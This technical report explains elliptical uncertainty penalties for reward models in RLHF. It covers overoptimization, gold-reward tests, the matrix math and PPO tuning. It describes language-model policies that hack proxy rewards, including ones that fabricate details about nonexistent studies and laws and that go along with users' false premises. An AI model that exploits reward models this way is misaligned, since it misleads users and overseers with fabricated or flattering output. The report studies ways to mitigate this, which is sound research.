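# Elliptical uncertainty penalties in language-model RLHF experiments

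## Reward models, overoptimization and the gold-reward test

An elliptical uncertainty penalty lowers the score that a reward model gives a response when the response looks unlike the reward model's training data. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turns a language model that merely continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In RLHF, the language model is trained to produce responses that score highly on the reward model, which imitates human preferences imperfectly. If training goes on long enough, the language model ends up producing responses that the reward model scores too highly. The penalty is an attempt to prevent this with little extra compute.

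### How RLHF works

The standard RLHF recipe has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Next, labelers rank several responses to the same prompt (four to nine for InstructGPT), and a second network, the reward model, trains on the resulting comparisons. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. No human judges the responses in this last step, which saves labeling costs but is risky.

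A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs by adding a linear layer that outputs a single number. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, who based an elliptical penalty on this structure, write it as follows. The network turns a prompt x and a response y into a vector e(x,y), the final embedding. The score is the dot product of that vector with a vector of weights φ, the reward head:

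r(x,y) = φ · e(x,y)

Labelers supply choices rather than scores, so training needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a labeler prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ at σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reward gap of 1 then means that labelers pick the better response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over the comparisons:

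L = −E[ log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ) ]

The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The reward therefore has no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. With a linear head, the difference in reward is φ · (e(x,y⁺) − e(x,y⁻)), so the comparisons constrain φ only along directions in which the training embeddings differ from one another. The elliptical width, which gives the penalty its name, is large for an embedding that points in the directions where φ is poorly constrained.

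The usual algorithm for the last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes responses that score better than expected more probable, a little at a time. Its objective is

maximize E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy and π₀ the fine-tuned model from which it started. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy shifts towards responses that π₀ would rarely write. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in training. That second reason makes it a crude defense against bad scores. It is crude because it charges for every departure from π₀, whether or not the reward model happens to be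 accurate there.

Best-of-n selection samples n responses from the language model without further training, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimization, as a smaller β does in PPO.

### Overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization using human judgments. They trained summarization policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, then asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

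Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward, the score being optimized, keeps rising while true quality falls. A reward model need not be poor for this to happen. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. The language model writes the first and second 49% of the time each, and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model correctly scores the first above the second, but a spurious feature gives the third the highest score. The reward model looks fine on ordinary samples because the third response rarely appears in them.

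In this example, best-of-n sampling raises average acceptability from 0.74 for a single draw to 0.84 for the best of four. The average falls to 0.47 for the best of a hundred, because a hundred draws include the third response 87% of the time and the reward model ranks it first whenever it is there. The reward model is the same in each case, but a larger n makes the samples more likely to include the response it overrates.

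### The gold-reward test

Paying people to judge thousands of responses at every stage of optimization is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced them with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022, published at ICML 2023). This gold model is a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work, and its score, the gold reward, is treated as the true reward. It labels 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scores higher as preferred. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, train on 90,000 of those labels. The experimenters then optimize a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and track both the proxy and gold scores.

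The gold reward rose and then fell, along curves regular enough to predict. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted these forms:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − c·log d)

For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2c). Larger proxies have a smaller c, so the peak is higher and occurs at a larger d. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, also held when checked up to n = 60,000.

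Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved random noise in the scores would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but would never make it fall. They attribute the fall mostly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where proxy and gold scores are less closely linked. If they are right, a penalty on unfamiliar responses addresses the main cause.

Their result on the KL penalty is less encouraging for penalties in general. In their runs, the penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence, and it acted like early stopping. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. The result still gives a useful standard for more elaborate penalties, which should reach a higher gold reward than a plain run stopped at the right moment.

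Two studies from 2026 reran the test with current models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as √(log M), so each further gain requires a multiple of all the data collected so far. The paper's theory also implies that a policy's usable KL divergence grows only with log M, which leaves plenty of room for methods that get more out of the same comparisons.

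In the other rerun, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), gold reward rose and then leveled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. This differs from the rise and fall that the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Wang and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a mild KL penalty, and they credit the plateau to that penalty. Still, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward came without a gain in gold reward. A flat gold curve can thus coexist with a good deal of exploitation, so the gap between proxy and gold reward deserves as much attention as a fall in gold reward.

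### What a gold model can stand for

The gold-reward test is well suited to comparing remedies for overoptimization. The gold model stays fixed and scores every response, and two methods can use the same proxy and starting point. The test can therefore show whether one method produces a policy that scores higher under the gold model.

The gold model is itself a learned model with errors, so people may not prefer the outputs it scores highly. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what humans actually want. They add that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so results with a gold model may not carry over to human labelers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) raises the same concern about its own results. Its 32-billion-parameter gold model and its proxies all belong to the Qwen3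 family, so part of the advantage it measures could come from shared priors rather than from human preference.

Wang and colleagues took more care than most with their gold reward. They averaged two gold models built on different families, which agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 calibration pairs. Judges from two other model families agreed with the gold reward 85% to 87% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. These figures come from different pairs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models agree with each other more than people do. That agreement could arise because the models all track quality or because they share a bias.

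Labels from a gold model are also usually cleaner than human ones. Aouad and colleagues ran a noisy version of the test in which about a third of the labels flipped. The same scaling held with a slightly looser fit, so random disagreement, at least, does not seem to undermine the test.

### Pessimism

Suppose a reward model scores response A at 2.0, with a likely error of 0.2, and response B at 2.5, with a likely error of 1.5. Ordinary optimization prefers B. Pessimistic optimization uses a lower estimate of the reward where the estimate is uncertain. Subtracting the error from each score leaves A with 1.8 and B with 1.0, so A wins. This can be the wrong choice, since B's true reward might be 4.0. The method relies on the assumption that a high score with a wide error is more often an overestimate than a sign of a better response. That assumption is more likely to hold as the search widens,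 because a search over thousands of responses favors the ones whose rewards the model overestimates. The amount of caution can be adjusted by subtracting only a fraction of the error, and B wins whenever that fraction is below about 0.38.

The uncertainty penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. When a system can gather more data, the standard approach is to add a bonus to uncertain options so that it tries them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without new data, the same bonus produces policies that confidently choose poorly supported actions. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtracted the bonus instead of adding it and proved that this penalty removes the harm done by options that look good only by chance. They also showed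 that no method, including theirs, can make up for data that never covered the best option.

RLHF is usually offline, since the comparisons are complete before PPO begins. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extended the argument to a reward that is linear in a fixed set of features. They constructed cases in which a policy that optimizes the plain reward estimate stays at least 0.1 short of the best achievable reward on average, however many comparisons it has. Under the same assumptions about coverage, a pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the features are known in advance and that the true reward is exactly linear in them. Real reward models learn their features from the same data, so the theorem supports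 pessimism as a principle but guarantees nothing about a particular language model.

### Scarce data and shared error

How much pessimism can achieve depends on where the reward model's errors come from. Some come from too little data. If few training comparisons resemble a response, its score is partly a guess, and more comparisons of that kind would correct it. A penalty can target these errors because data coverage is measurable. They also seem to be a large share of the problem. When Wang and colleagues selected the best of 64 responses, the portion of the proxy gain not matched by gold reward fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000.

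Other errors occur throughout the data. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained from human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. When labelers consistently reward the appearance of success, more labels repeat the mistake and reduce the reward model's uncertainty about it. Because these responses are similar to the training data, a penalty on unfamiliar responses doesn't discourage them. Ensembles of reward models have a similar weakness. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the members can all agree on a spurious feature.

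A case from Wang and colleagues falls between the two. Their proxies, built on different model families but trained on the same pool of comparisons, were both insensitive to factual correctness. Answers that went along with a user's wrong suggestion received about the same proxy reward as answers that did not, but their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Policies trained against one of the proxies invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of probes. The training prompts rarely contained false premises, so scarce data may be part of the cause. But fluent false answers look a lot like fluent true ones, so a measure of resemblance to the training data probably would not separate them.

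The gold-reward test revealed this blindness only because the gold models were better on facts than the proxies. It cannot reveal errors like the robot-hand one, where the labelers themselves are wrong, because the test defines the gold model's labels as correct. A penalty that succeeds in this test has therefore been shown to work only when the labelers are never systematically wrong.

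## How the uncertainty is computed from final embeddings

The elliptical width measures how poorly the preference data cover a response's final embedding. Computing it requires only a matrix M that summarizes the embeddings in the reward model's training data, not new labels or a second reward model. Two reasonable versions of M that differ in what they include can rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

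### From training data to a width

Zhang and colleagues compute the width in five steps:

1. Train the reward model as usual, then freeze it.
2. Run every response in the preference data, chosen and rejected alike, through the frozen model and keep its final embedding e, a vector with d entries.
3. Form the outer product e e′ of each embedding with itself, a d × d table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of e times the j-th. Add up all these tables, plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix: M = λI + Σ e e′.
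4. Invert M once and store the result.
5. For each new response, take the embedding that the reward model produces anyway and compute b·√(e′ M⁻¹ e).

The regularizer λI makes M invertible even if the data doesn't cover some directions. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters has embeddings with 4,096 entries, so M has about 17 million entries, which is small compared with the model.

M has d perpendicular eigenvectors. The eigenvalue for each is λ plus the sum of the training embeddings' squared components along it. The squared width is the sum of the new embedding's squared components along these eigenvectors, each divided by the corresponding eigenvalue. If λ is 1 and the training embeddings contribute 9,999 along one eigenvector, a new embedding of length 1 in that direction has a width of 0.01. In a direction where the training embeddings have no component, its width would be 1.

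The average squared width over the m training embeddings is at most d/m, where d is the number of entries in each embedding. For 100,000 comparisons, which give 200,000 embeddings, this limit is about 0.02 when d is 4,096, so a typical width is 0.14 or less. A width of 0.5 for a new response would be unusually large.

This calculation does not use the labels, so M is the same whichever response the labelers preferred. A topic on which they constantly disagreed therefore gets the same width as one on which they always agreed, provided both topics have equally many embeddings.

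### From plausible reward heads to a bound

The width becomes an error bound by way of a set of plausible reward heads. Let φ̂ be the head that training produced and φ* the head that would give true rewards. The plausible heads form an ellipsoid around φ̂:

(φ − φ̂)′ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where M is large and long where M is small, and the radius b sets its overall size. Suppose that φ* lies inside it, and write Δ for φ* − φ̂. The error in a response's reward is then e·Δ. Inserting a square root of M and its inverse, which cancel, gives

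e·Δ = (M^(−½) e) · (M^(½) Δ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Therefore

|e·Δ| ≤ √(e′ M⁻¹ e) · √(Δ′ M Δ) ≤ b · √(e′ M⁻¹ e)

This bound is tight because the head φ̂ − b·M⁻¹e / √(e′ M⁻¹ e) lies on the surface of the ellipsoid and lowers the response's reward by exactly b times the width. Subtracting b times the width from a response's reward therefore gives the lowest reward that any plausible head assigns to it. The head that assigns this lowest reward usually differs between responses.

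### Origins in bandit problems

The formula comes from the study of bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and sees a noisy reward for that arm alone. LinUCB, a standard algorithm for rewards that are linear in known features, picks the arm with the highest sum of estimated reward and width. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen et al., 2020) extends LinUCB by learning the features with a deep network and applying the same width formula to its last hidden layer.

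An earlier method, NeuralUCB, computes uncertainty from all the network's weights. Its matrix has a row for every weight, so a 7-billion-parameter reward model would need 7 billion rows. Xu and colleagues reduced the matrix to d × d by restricting the uncertainty to the last layer, and proved that the learner's average shortfall per round still shrinks towards zero. Zhang and colleagues follow their approach.

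A bandit learner favors arms with large widths, and the data it gathers on them shrinks those widths. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites a limit on how many embeddings can have a width above a given threshold. The number is at most proportional to d, as long as each such embedding is added to the matrix when it appears. Offline RLHF lacks this safeguard because its matrix never changes, so the policy can keep writing responses with large widths throughout training.

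### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues puts the bound in this form, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

|true reward − estimated reward| ≤ b · √(e′ M⁻¹ e) + constant

A smaller δ requires a larger b. In practice they tune b rather than derive it.

The theorem assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its neural tangent kernel matrix is positive definite. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. Positive definiteness means, roughly, that the network can fit each training input separately. At infinite width, the weights barely move during training, and the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point. The true reward then equals e·φ* plus a term from the layers below the head, and the theorem's constant is an upper bound on that term.

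Zhang and colleagues drop the constant because it is the same for every response and so cannot affect a comparison of uncertainties. But the constant is only a ceiling on the leftover, which varies from response to response. If the lower layers represent legal advice badly and recipes well, the width will not reflect the difference.

They defend the infinite-width assumption by citing earlier work that successfully used a similar approximation to fine-tune language models. Their argument for concentrating on the head is more intuitive. Pretraining on huge amounts of text produces general-purpose embeddings, whereas the head depends entirely on the preference data. They cite experiments in which retraining only the last layer, on a small dataset free of some spurious correlation, made a network much more robust to that correlation. These experiments suggest that the embeddings usually contain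 the right information, but they don't show that the uncertainty width is large where the head is wrong, since a head can learn a spurious feature from plentiful data.

Ono and colleagues provide a more direct check, although they use a sphere of plausible heads instead of an ellipsoid. For each response, they calculated how much the head's weights would have to change to flip the sign of the response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the responses sampled for the same prompt. They then made random changes to the whole reward model and recorded how often the sign stayed the same. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72. Some of that correlation must come from easy cases, such as responses that score far above average and keep their sign under almost any change. Still, the head seems to account for a fair share of the whole model's sensitivity.

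### Why comparisons carry information only about differences

A comparison constrains the head only along e⁺ − e⁻, the difference between the preferred and rejected embeddings, whereas a bandit learner observes a reward for one arm, which constrains the head along that arm's own features. Both responses answer the same prompt, so much of what the embeddings encode about the prompt probably cancels in the subtraction.

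Zhu and colleagues accordingly build their matrix from differences:

M = λI + Σ (e⁺ − e⁻)(e⁺ − e⁻)′

They divide the sum by the number of comparisons, which only moves a factor from the width to the radius. When labelers rank several responses, the sum includes every pair of those responses. Xiong and colleagues use the same matrix of differences.

A line of algebra connects it to the single-embedding matrix of Zhang and colleagues. For any pair,

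e⁺e⁺′ + e⁻e⁻′ = ½(e⁺ − e⁻)(e⁺ − e⁻)′ + ½(e⁺ + e⁻)(e⁺ + e⁻)′

The single-embedding matrix adds two terms. The term with the differences represents the information the comparison can provide, apart from a factor of ½ that the choice of b can absorb. The term with the sums reflects what the two responses share, which the label contains no information about.

An example invented for this report shows how much this can matter. Each of 100 comparisons is between a response with embedding (1, 0.5) and one with embedding (1, −0.5), and λ is 1. The single-embedding matrix is diagonal with entries 201 and 51, and the difference matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 101. Two new responses are measured from a reference at (1, 0). One, at (2, 0), has more of the first feature, and the other, at (1, 1), has more of the second.

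| Step from the reference | Width, single embeddings | Width, differences |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The ranking reverses with single embeddings. The step along the first feature looks safer because all 200 training responses contained that feature, even though they contained it in equal amounts and no labeler ever had to choose between more of it and less.

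The reward heads (0, 1) and (5, 1) both put a gap of exactly 1 between the responses in every training pair, so they fit the labels equally well. But (0, 1) gives the response at (2, 0) no advantage over the reference, while (5, 1) gives it an advantage of 5. Which head training produces depends only on the regularizer or on chance details of the training run. If training produces something like (5, 1), a policy can raise its reward without limit by adding more of the first feature, and a penalty computed from the single-embedding matrix would barely discourage this.

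Xiong and colleagues interpret the width in terms of disagreement between heads, which fits this case well. For any two heads, the width of a new pair's difference is an upper limit on the ratio of their disagreement about that pair to their total disagreement about the training pairs. λ adds a little to the training disagreement so that it is never zero. If the width is large, two heads can agree almost perfectly on the training data and still disagree about the new pair.

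The example also shows a weak step in the proof of Theorem 3.1. Zhang and colleagues take their radius from a 2017 result by Lihong Li, Yu Lu and Dengyong Zhou for bandits where each observation depends on a single embedding, a condition that comparisons do not meet. The heads (0, 1) and (5, 1) fit the data equally well, but under the single-embedding matrix they are √(201 × 5²), or about 71, apart. An ellipsoid centered on one contains the other only if its radius b is at least 71, and the required radius grows with the square root of the number of comparisons. A radius of 71 gives the correct error bound of 5 for the step (1, 0), but a far too cautious bound of 9.9 for the well-tested step (0, 1). With the difference matrix, a radius of 5 covers both heads and gives bounds of 5 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0, 1).

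Missing comparisons can cause problems, as shared features can. Suppose labelers compare response A with B 10,000 times and C with D 10,000 times. All four responses appear often, but no comparisons connect A to C, so their relative reward remains unknown. Zhu and colleagues discuss the case where every response has its own reward. The difference matrix then describes a graph whose links are the comparisons, and the data determine all relative rewards only if the graph is connected.

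Real embeddings are less extreme than the example because they have thousands of directions, and the two responses in a pair probably differ at least slightly in most of them. The single-embedding matrix also remains a sensible measure of whether a response resembles the training data at all, since a direction absent from the embeddings is absent from their differences too. The two matrices give different uncertainties for features that are common in the data but rarely vary within a pair. Zhang and colleagues tested only the single-embedding version, so their experiments do not show how often policies exploit such features.

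### The reference vector

A difference matrix has to be used with differences. A reward has no natural zero, so the uncertainty of a single response's reward, taken alone, includes uncertainty about an arbitrary constant. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by subtracting a reference vector v from every embedding before computing the width:

√((e − v)′ M⁻¹ (e − v))

Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses, whose embeddings are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The data compares only these two, so the difference matrix covers only the second coordinate. Without a reference vector, the width of (1, 1) grows without limit as λ shrinks, and is already about 10 when λ is 0.01. With the reference vector v set to (1, 0), the width never exceeds 1. Subtracting v from every embedding changes the penalty but not the ranking by estimated reward. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v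 to the most common embedding in the data.

Xiong and colleagues use the reference vector, usually setting it to the average embedding of a reference policy, typically the fine-tuned model from which RLHF starts. A single vector can cancel only what all responses have in common, while a reference response, an acceptable answer to the same prompt, can also cancel what is specific to the prompt. Neither fixes the problem with a single-embedding matrix. In the invented example, both widths are already measured from a reference, and the untested step still has a width of 0.07.

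Xiong and colleagues also prove what a policy gains from the uncertainty penalty, assuming a linear reward and a KL penalty. They consider one version that averages the policy's embeddings and computes a single width for the average, and another that computes a width for every response and averages the widths. The first width is never larger than the second and can be much smaller. In the example, a policy that takes the steps (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often has an average step of zero and therefore no penalty under the first version, although each response has a width of 0.10.

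With the single width, the trained policy falls short of any other policy by at most twice that policy's penalty. The reference policy's penalty is zero, so with high probability the trained policy is at least as good as the reference, however poorly the data cover the space. The response-by-response version has a weaker bound, but developers can use its penalized reward directly in PPO.

### How large the radius would have to be

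Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the radius. For a matrix that averages over n comparisons, it is an unspecified constant times

√( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

B is a limit on the length of the reward head. γ represents the flattest slope that the theory allows for the logistic function σ, which is steepest where the two responses score equally and nearly flat where one scores far higher.

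The error bound is loose for realistic numbers. If d is 4,096, n is 100,000, rewards range from −4 to 4, the unspecified constant is 1, and the small terms are ignored, the radius is about 11.5. The bound is this radius times the width. Because the matrix here is an average rather than a sum, its widths are much larger than the earlier ones, and the difference between two paired responses typically has a width of about √4,096, or 64. The bound therefore allows an error of more than 700 in the reward gap between them, when rewards span a range of only 8. So the theory is useful for the shape of the ellipsoid, meaning which directions are more uncertain, but its size has to come from tuning.

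### Weighting each comparison by the logistic slope

Much of the looseness comes from treating every comparison as if its slope were the flattest possible. The last-layer Laplace approximation, a standard method for estimating uncertainty in a trained network, uses the actual slopes. It starts from a Gaussian prior over reward heads and approximates the distribution of heads after training by another Gaussian, centered on φ̂, whose spread depends on how sharply the training loss curves there. The matrix is

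H = λI + Σ σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) (e⁺ − e⁻)(e⁺ − e⁻)′

where m is the gap in reward that the model predicts between the two responses. The weight σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is the logistic slope. It is 0.25 for a tie, 0.10 for a gap of 2 and 0.018 for a gap of 4, so a close call counts about fourteen times as much as an easy one. This makes sense, because when the model already expects one response to win 98% of the time, seeing it win reveals little about the head.

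Under this approximation, √(e′ H⁻¹ e) is the standard deviation of the response's reward, and λ expresses how confident the prior was. In the invented example, a head that separates each pair by 1 gives every comparison a weight of about 0.20, which raises the width of the step (0, 1) from 0.10 to 0.22. The step (1, 0) keeps a width of 1.0, the prior's standard deviation, because the data contain no information about that step.

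*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes a linear head of this kind but omits the weights because of active learning, where a developer uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label next. Each batch of labels changes the head and therefore all the weights, so the whole sum would have to be recomputed every time. This reason does not apply to an RLHF run with a frozen reward model, where the weights need to be computed only once.

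The linear head in *RewardUQ* also combines a difference matrix with the embedding of a single response, without a reference vector, which is the combination Zhu and colleagues warn about. *RewardUQ* addresses the problem for its ensembles. Because the training loss ignores constant shifts, the members' scores could drift apart by meaningless constants, so an extra loss term keeps them centered near zero. In the linear head, only the prior limits this ambiguity.

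Ono and colleagues describe a version without this flaw, as a Bayesian counterpart to their own method. They measure each embedding relative to a reference, the average embedding of the responses to the same prompt. The ratio of a response's advantage to the resulting width determines the probability that the advantage has the wrong sign. If both are 0.5, that probability is about 16%. Their actual method uses a sphere of heads, which is equivalent to replacing the matrix with the identity and treats all directions as equally uncertain. The sphere is cruder, but it doesn't require the reward model's training data, which developers who use someone else's reward model often lack.

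### The covariance of supervised-model responses

Another way to manage without preference data is to measure how far a response lies from what the supervised fine-tuned model normally writes. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, sample responses from that model, compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of their embeddings, and subtract a multiple of

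√( (e − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ) )

from the reward. Statisticians know this quantity as the Mahalanobis distance. It has the same form as the elliptical width, with μ in the role of the reference vector, and the paper's appendix proves that the penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism.

This distance, however, measures how unusual a response is rather than how much evidence supports its score. M is a sum, so widths shrink as data accumulate, whereas a covariance is an average, so the distance of a typical response stays the same however many responses the developer samples. The distance also gives a simple test for outliers. If the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance has a known distribution, and Miao and colleagues flag responses at distances that fewer than 1% of ordinary responses would reach.

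The covariance also includes variation between prompts. Suppose the amount of the first feature varies from prompt to prompt, but is always the same in both responses to a given prompt. Changes in that feature then get low uncertainty under the covariance but high uncertainty under a difference matrix, because no comparison has tested them. In this respect the covariance resembles the single-embedding matrix.

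Miao and colleagues compute the distance in their reward model's information bottleneck, not in ordinary final embeddings. The bottleneck is a compressed layer that training pushes to keep what predicts preferences and discard the rest. In tests with 15 datasets and four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, responses that GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking lay much farther out than other responses. They report not seeing this pattern in standard reward models. This is a reason for caution about any method that relies on distances between ordinary embeddings, but it does not directly test the elliptical width, whose matrix comes from the preference data.

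### The Gaussian-process alternative

Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, which predicts a value for a new point from its similarity to known points and gives a variance for each prediction. They measured the similarity between two embeddings with the usual Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖e − e₂‖² / 2l²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length l sets how quickly it falls. The variance is low for a response close to many training embeddings and rises towards 1 as the response gets farther from all of them.

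With a dot-product kernel, the Gaussian process becomes Bayesian linear regression, and its standard deviation is the single-embedding elliptical width times the noise level, with λ equal to the noise variance. Using the single-embedding matrix therefore assumes training on numerical scores, as in ordinary regression, rather than on comparisons. With a Gaussian kernel, the two measures differ most for extreme responses. Doubling an embedding's length doubles its elliptical width, whereas the Gaussian process's uncertainty levels off once a response is far from all the data.

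An exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with a row for every training point, and Zhang and colleagues built theirs from 2,000 randomly chosen points. They compared the Gaussian process's uncertainty with the elliptical width during PPO training on two datasets. On Anthropic HH, a collection of dialogues with an AI assistant, the two behaved similarly. On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries, the Gaussian process's uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. The elliptical width stayed low over those steps, so they chose it and left Bayesian methods for later work.

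The evidence for that choice is thin, since it comes from one stretch of training on one dataset. In addition, the elliptical width used the whole preference dataset, while the Gaussian process used only 2,000 points. With so few points, an ordinary response may have no close neighbor, which could by itself explain the early rise.

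## Subtracting the uncertainty from each response's reward in PPO

The simplest way to use the elliptical width is to subtract a multiple of it from each response's reward before PPO updates the policy. This sample-wise penalty takes one extra line of arithmetic, but other parts of PPO can cancel it, weaken it or let it outweigh the reward.

### How the penalty enters PPO

At each training step, the reward model scores the policy's response as usual. PPO then updates the policy with the penalized reward

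r(x,y) − b · √(e′ M⁻¹ e)

in place of r(x,y), alongside the usual KL penalty. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model, computing the width takes about 17 million multiplications, which is trivial next to the billions of operations that the model needs for every token.

PPO updates the policy according to how much each response's reward differs from the typical reward for its prompt, which a second network, the critic, predicts. If all responses to a prompt have the same width, the critic learns to include the penalty in its prediction, and the penalty then has no effect on the policy. The penalty can therefore steer the policy away from unfamiliar kinds of answers but not from unfamiliar topics, which come from the prompts.

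The effect of a difference in penalty depends on the KL coefficient β. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), so an extra penalty P multiplies the response's relative probability by exp(−P/β). Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.05 when they trained on human preferences. With that β, an extra penalty of 0.1 cuts a response's relative probability to about 14% of its previous value, and an extra 0.5 nearly eliminates the response. Real PPO runs stop well short of this optimum, but b still needs to be chosen carefully because small differences in penalty can have large effects.

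### Reward scaling and the learning rate

Some PPO implementations divide every reward by a running standard deviation, which keeps the size of the updates similar across reward models. Zhang and colleagues found that this standard deviation kept growing during training, so the policy received smaller and smaller rewards. Training worked better once they removed the division.

They then ran into another problem. Without the division, subtracting the penalty from the reward acted like a lower learning rate. Suppose two responses score 1 and 3 and have penalties of 0.2 and 1.2. Their penalized rewards are 0.8 and 1.8. The ranking is the same, but the gap has halved, and so has the push towards the better response. This happens whenever high scores come with large uncertainties, which is when a penalty is needed.

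The adversarial method AdvPO restores the reward's original scale by multiplying the reduced reward by a factor computed from the running means of the reward before and after subtraction. This is fragile because a reward has no natural zero. If the mean reward is 0.5 and the mean penalty is 0.6, the mean after subtraction is −0.1. Restoring the original mean would then require a factor of −5, which would turn the best response into the worst. A ratio of standard deviations would avoid this because it is always positive and unaffected by constant shifts.

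The comparison with a learning rate may also be slightly inaccurate. These experiments use AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so uniformly smaller rewards should not slow training much. They do give the KL penalty more relative weight, since halving every reward has the same effect on the objective as doubling β.

A policy trained with the uncertainty penalty might beat plain PPO after 1,000 steps only because it has stayed closer to its starting point, which early stopping would also achieve. Comparing the two policies at equal KL divergence from that starting point would show whether the penalty has any other effect.

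### Too large a coefficient

A small radius b may leave the true reward head outside the ellipsoid, while a large one penalizes uncertainty so heavily that the policy can't improve. Zhang and colleagues tuned b² for AdvPO over 1, 5, 10 and 15, looking for the value with the highest reward on validation prompts among those that kept average uncertainty stable late in training. Outside a gold-reward test, the validation reward can only come from the proxy reward model, and selecting on it alone would favor weak penalties. The stability condition is therefore the main safeguard against overoptimization.

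In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran a sweep that included extreme settings, using a different kind of uncertainty. Their reward model, PURM, outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response instead of a single score. The training loss averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both responses' reward distributions. It favors a small σ when the model ranks a pair correctly and a large σ when it ranks the pair wrongly.

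PURM's uncertainty u is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and the distributions of many other responses. For two Gaussians, the overlap is

√( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) )

which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. The penalized reward is μ − λu.

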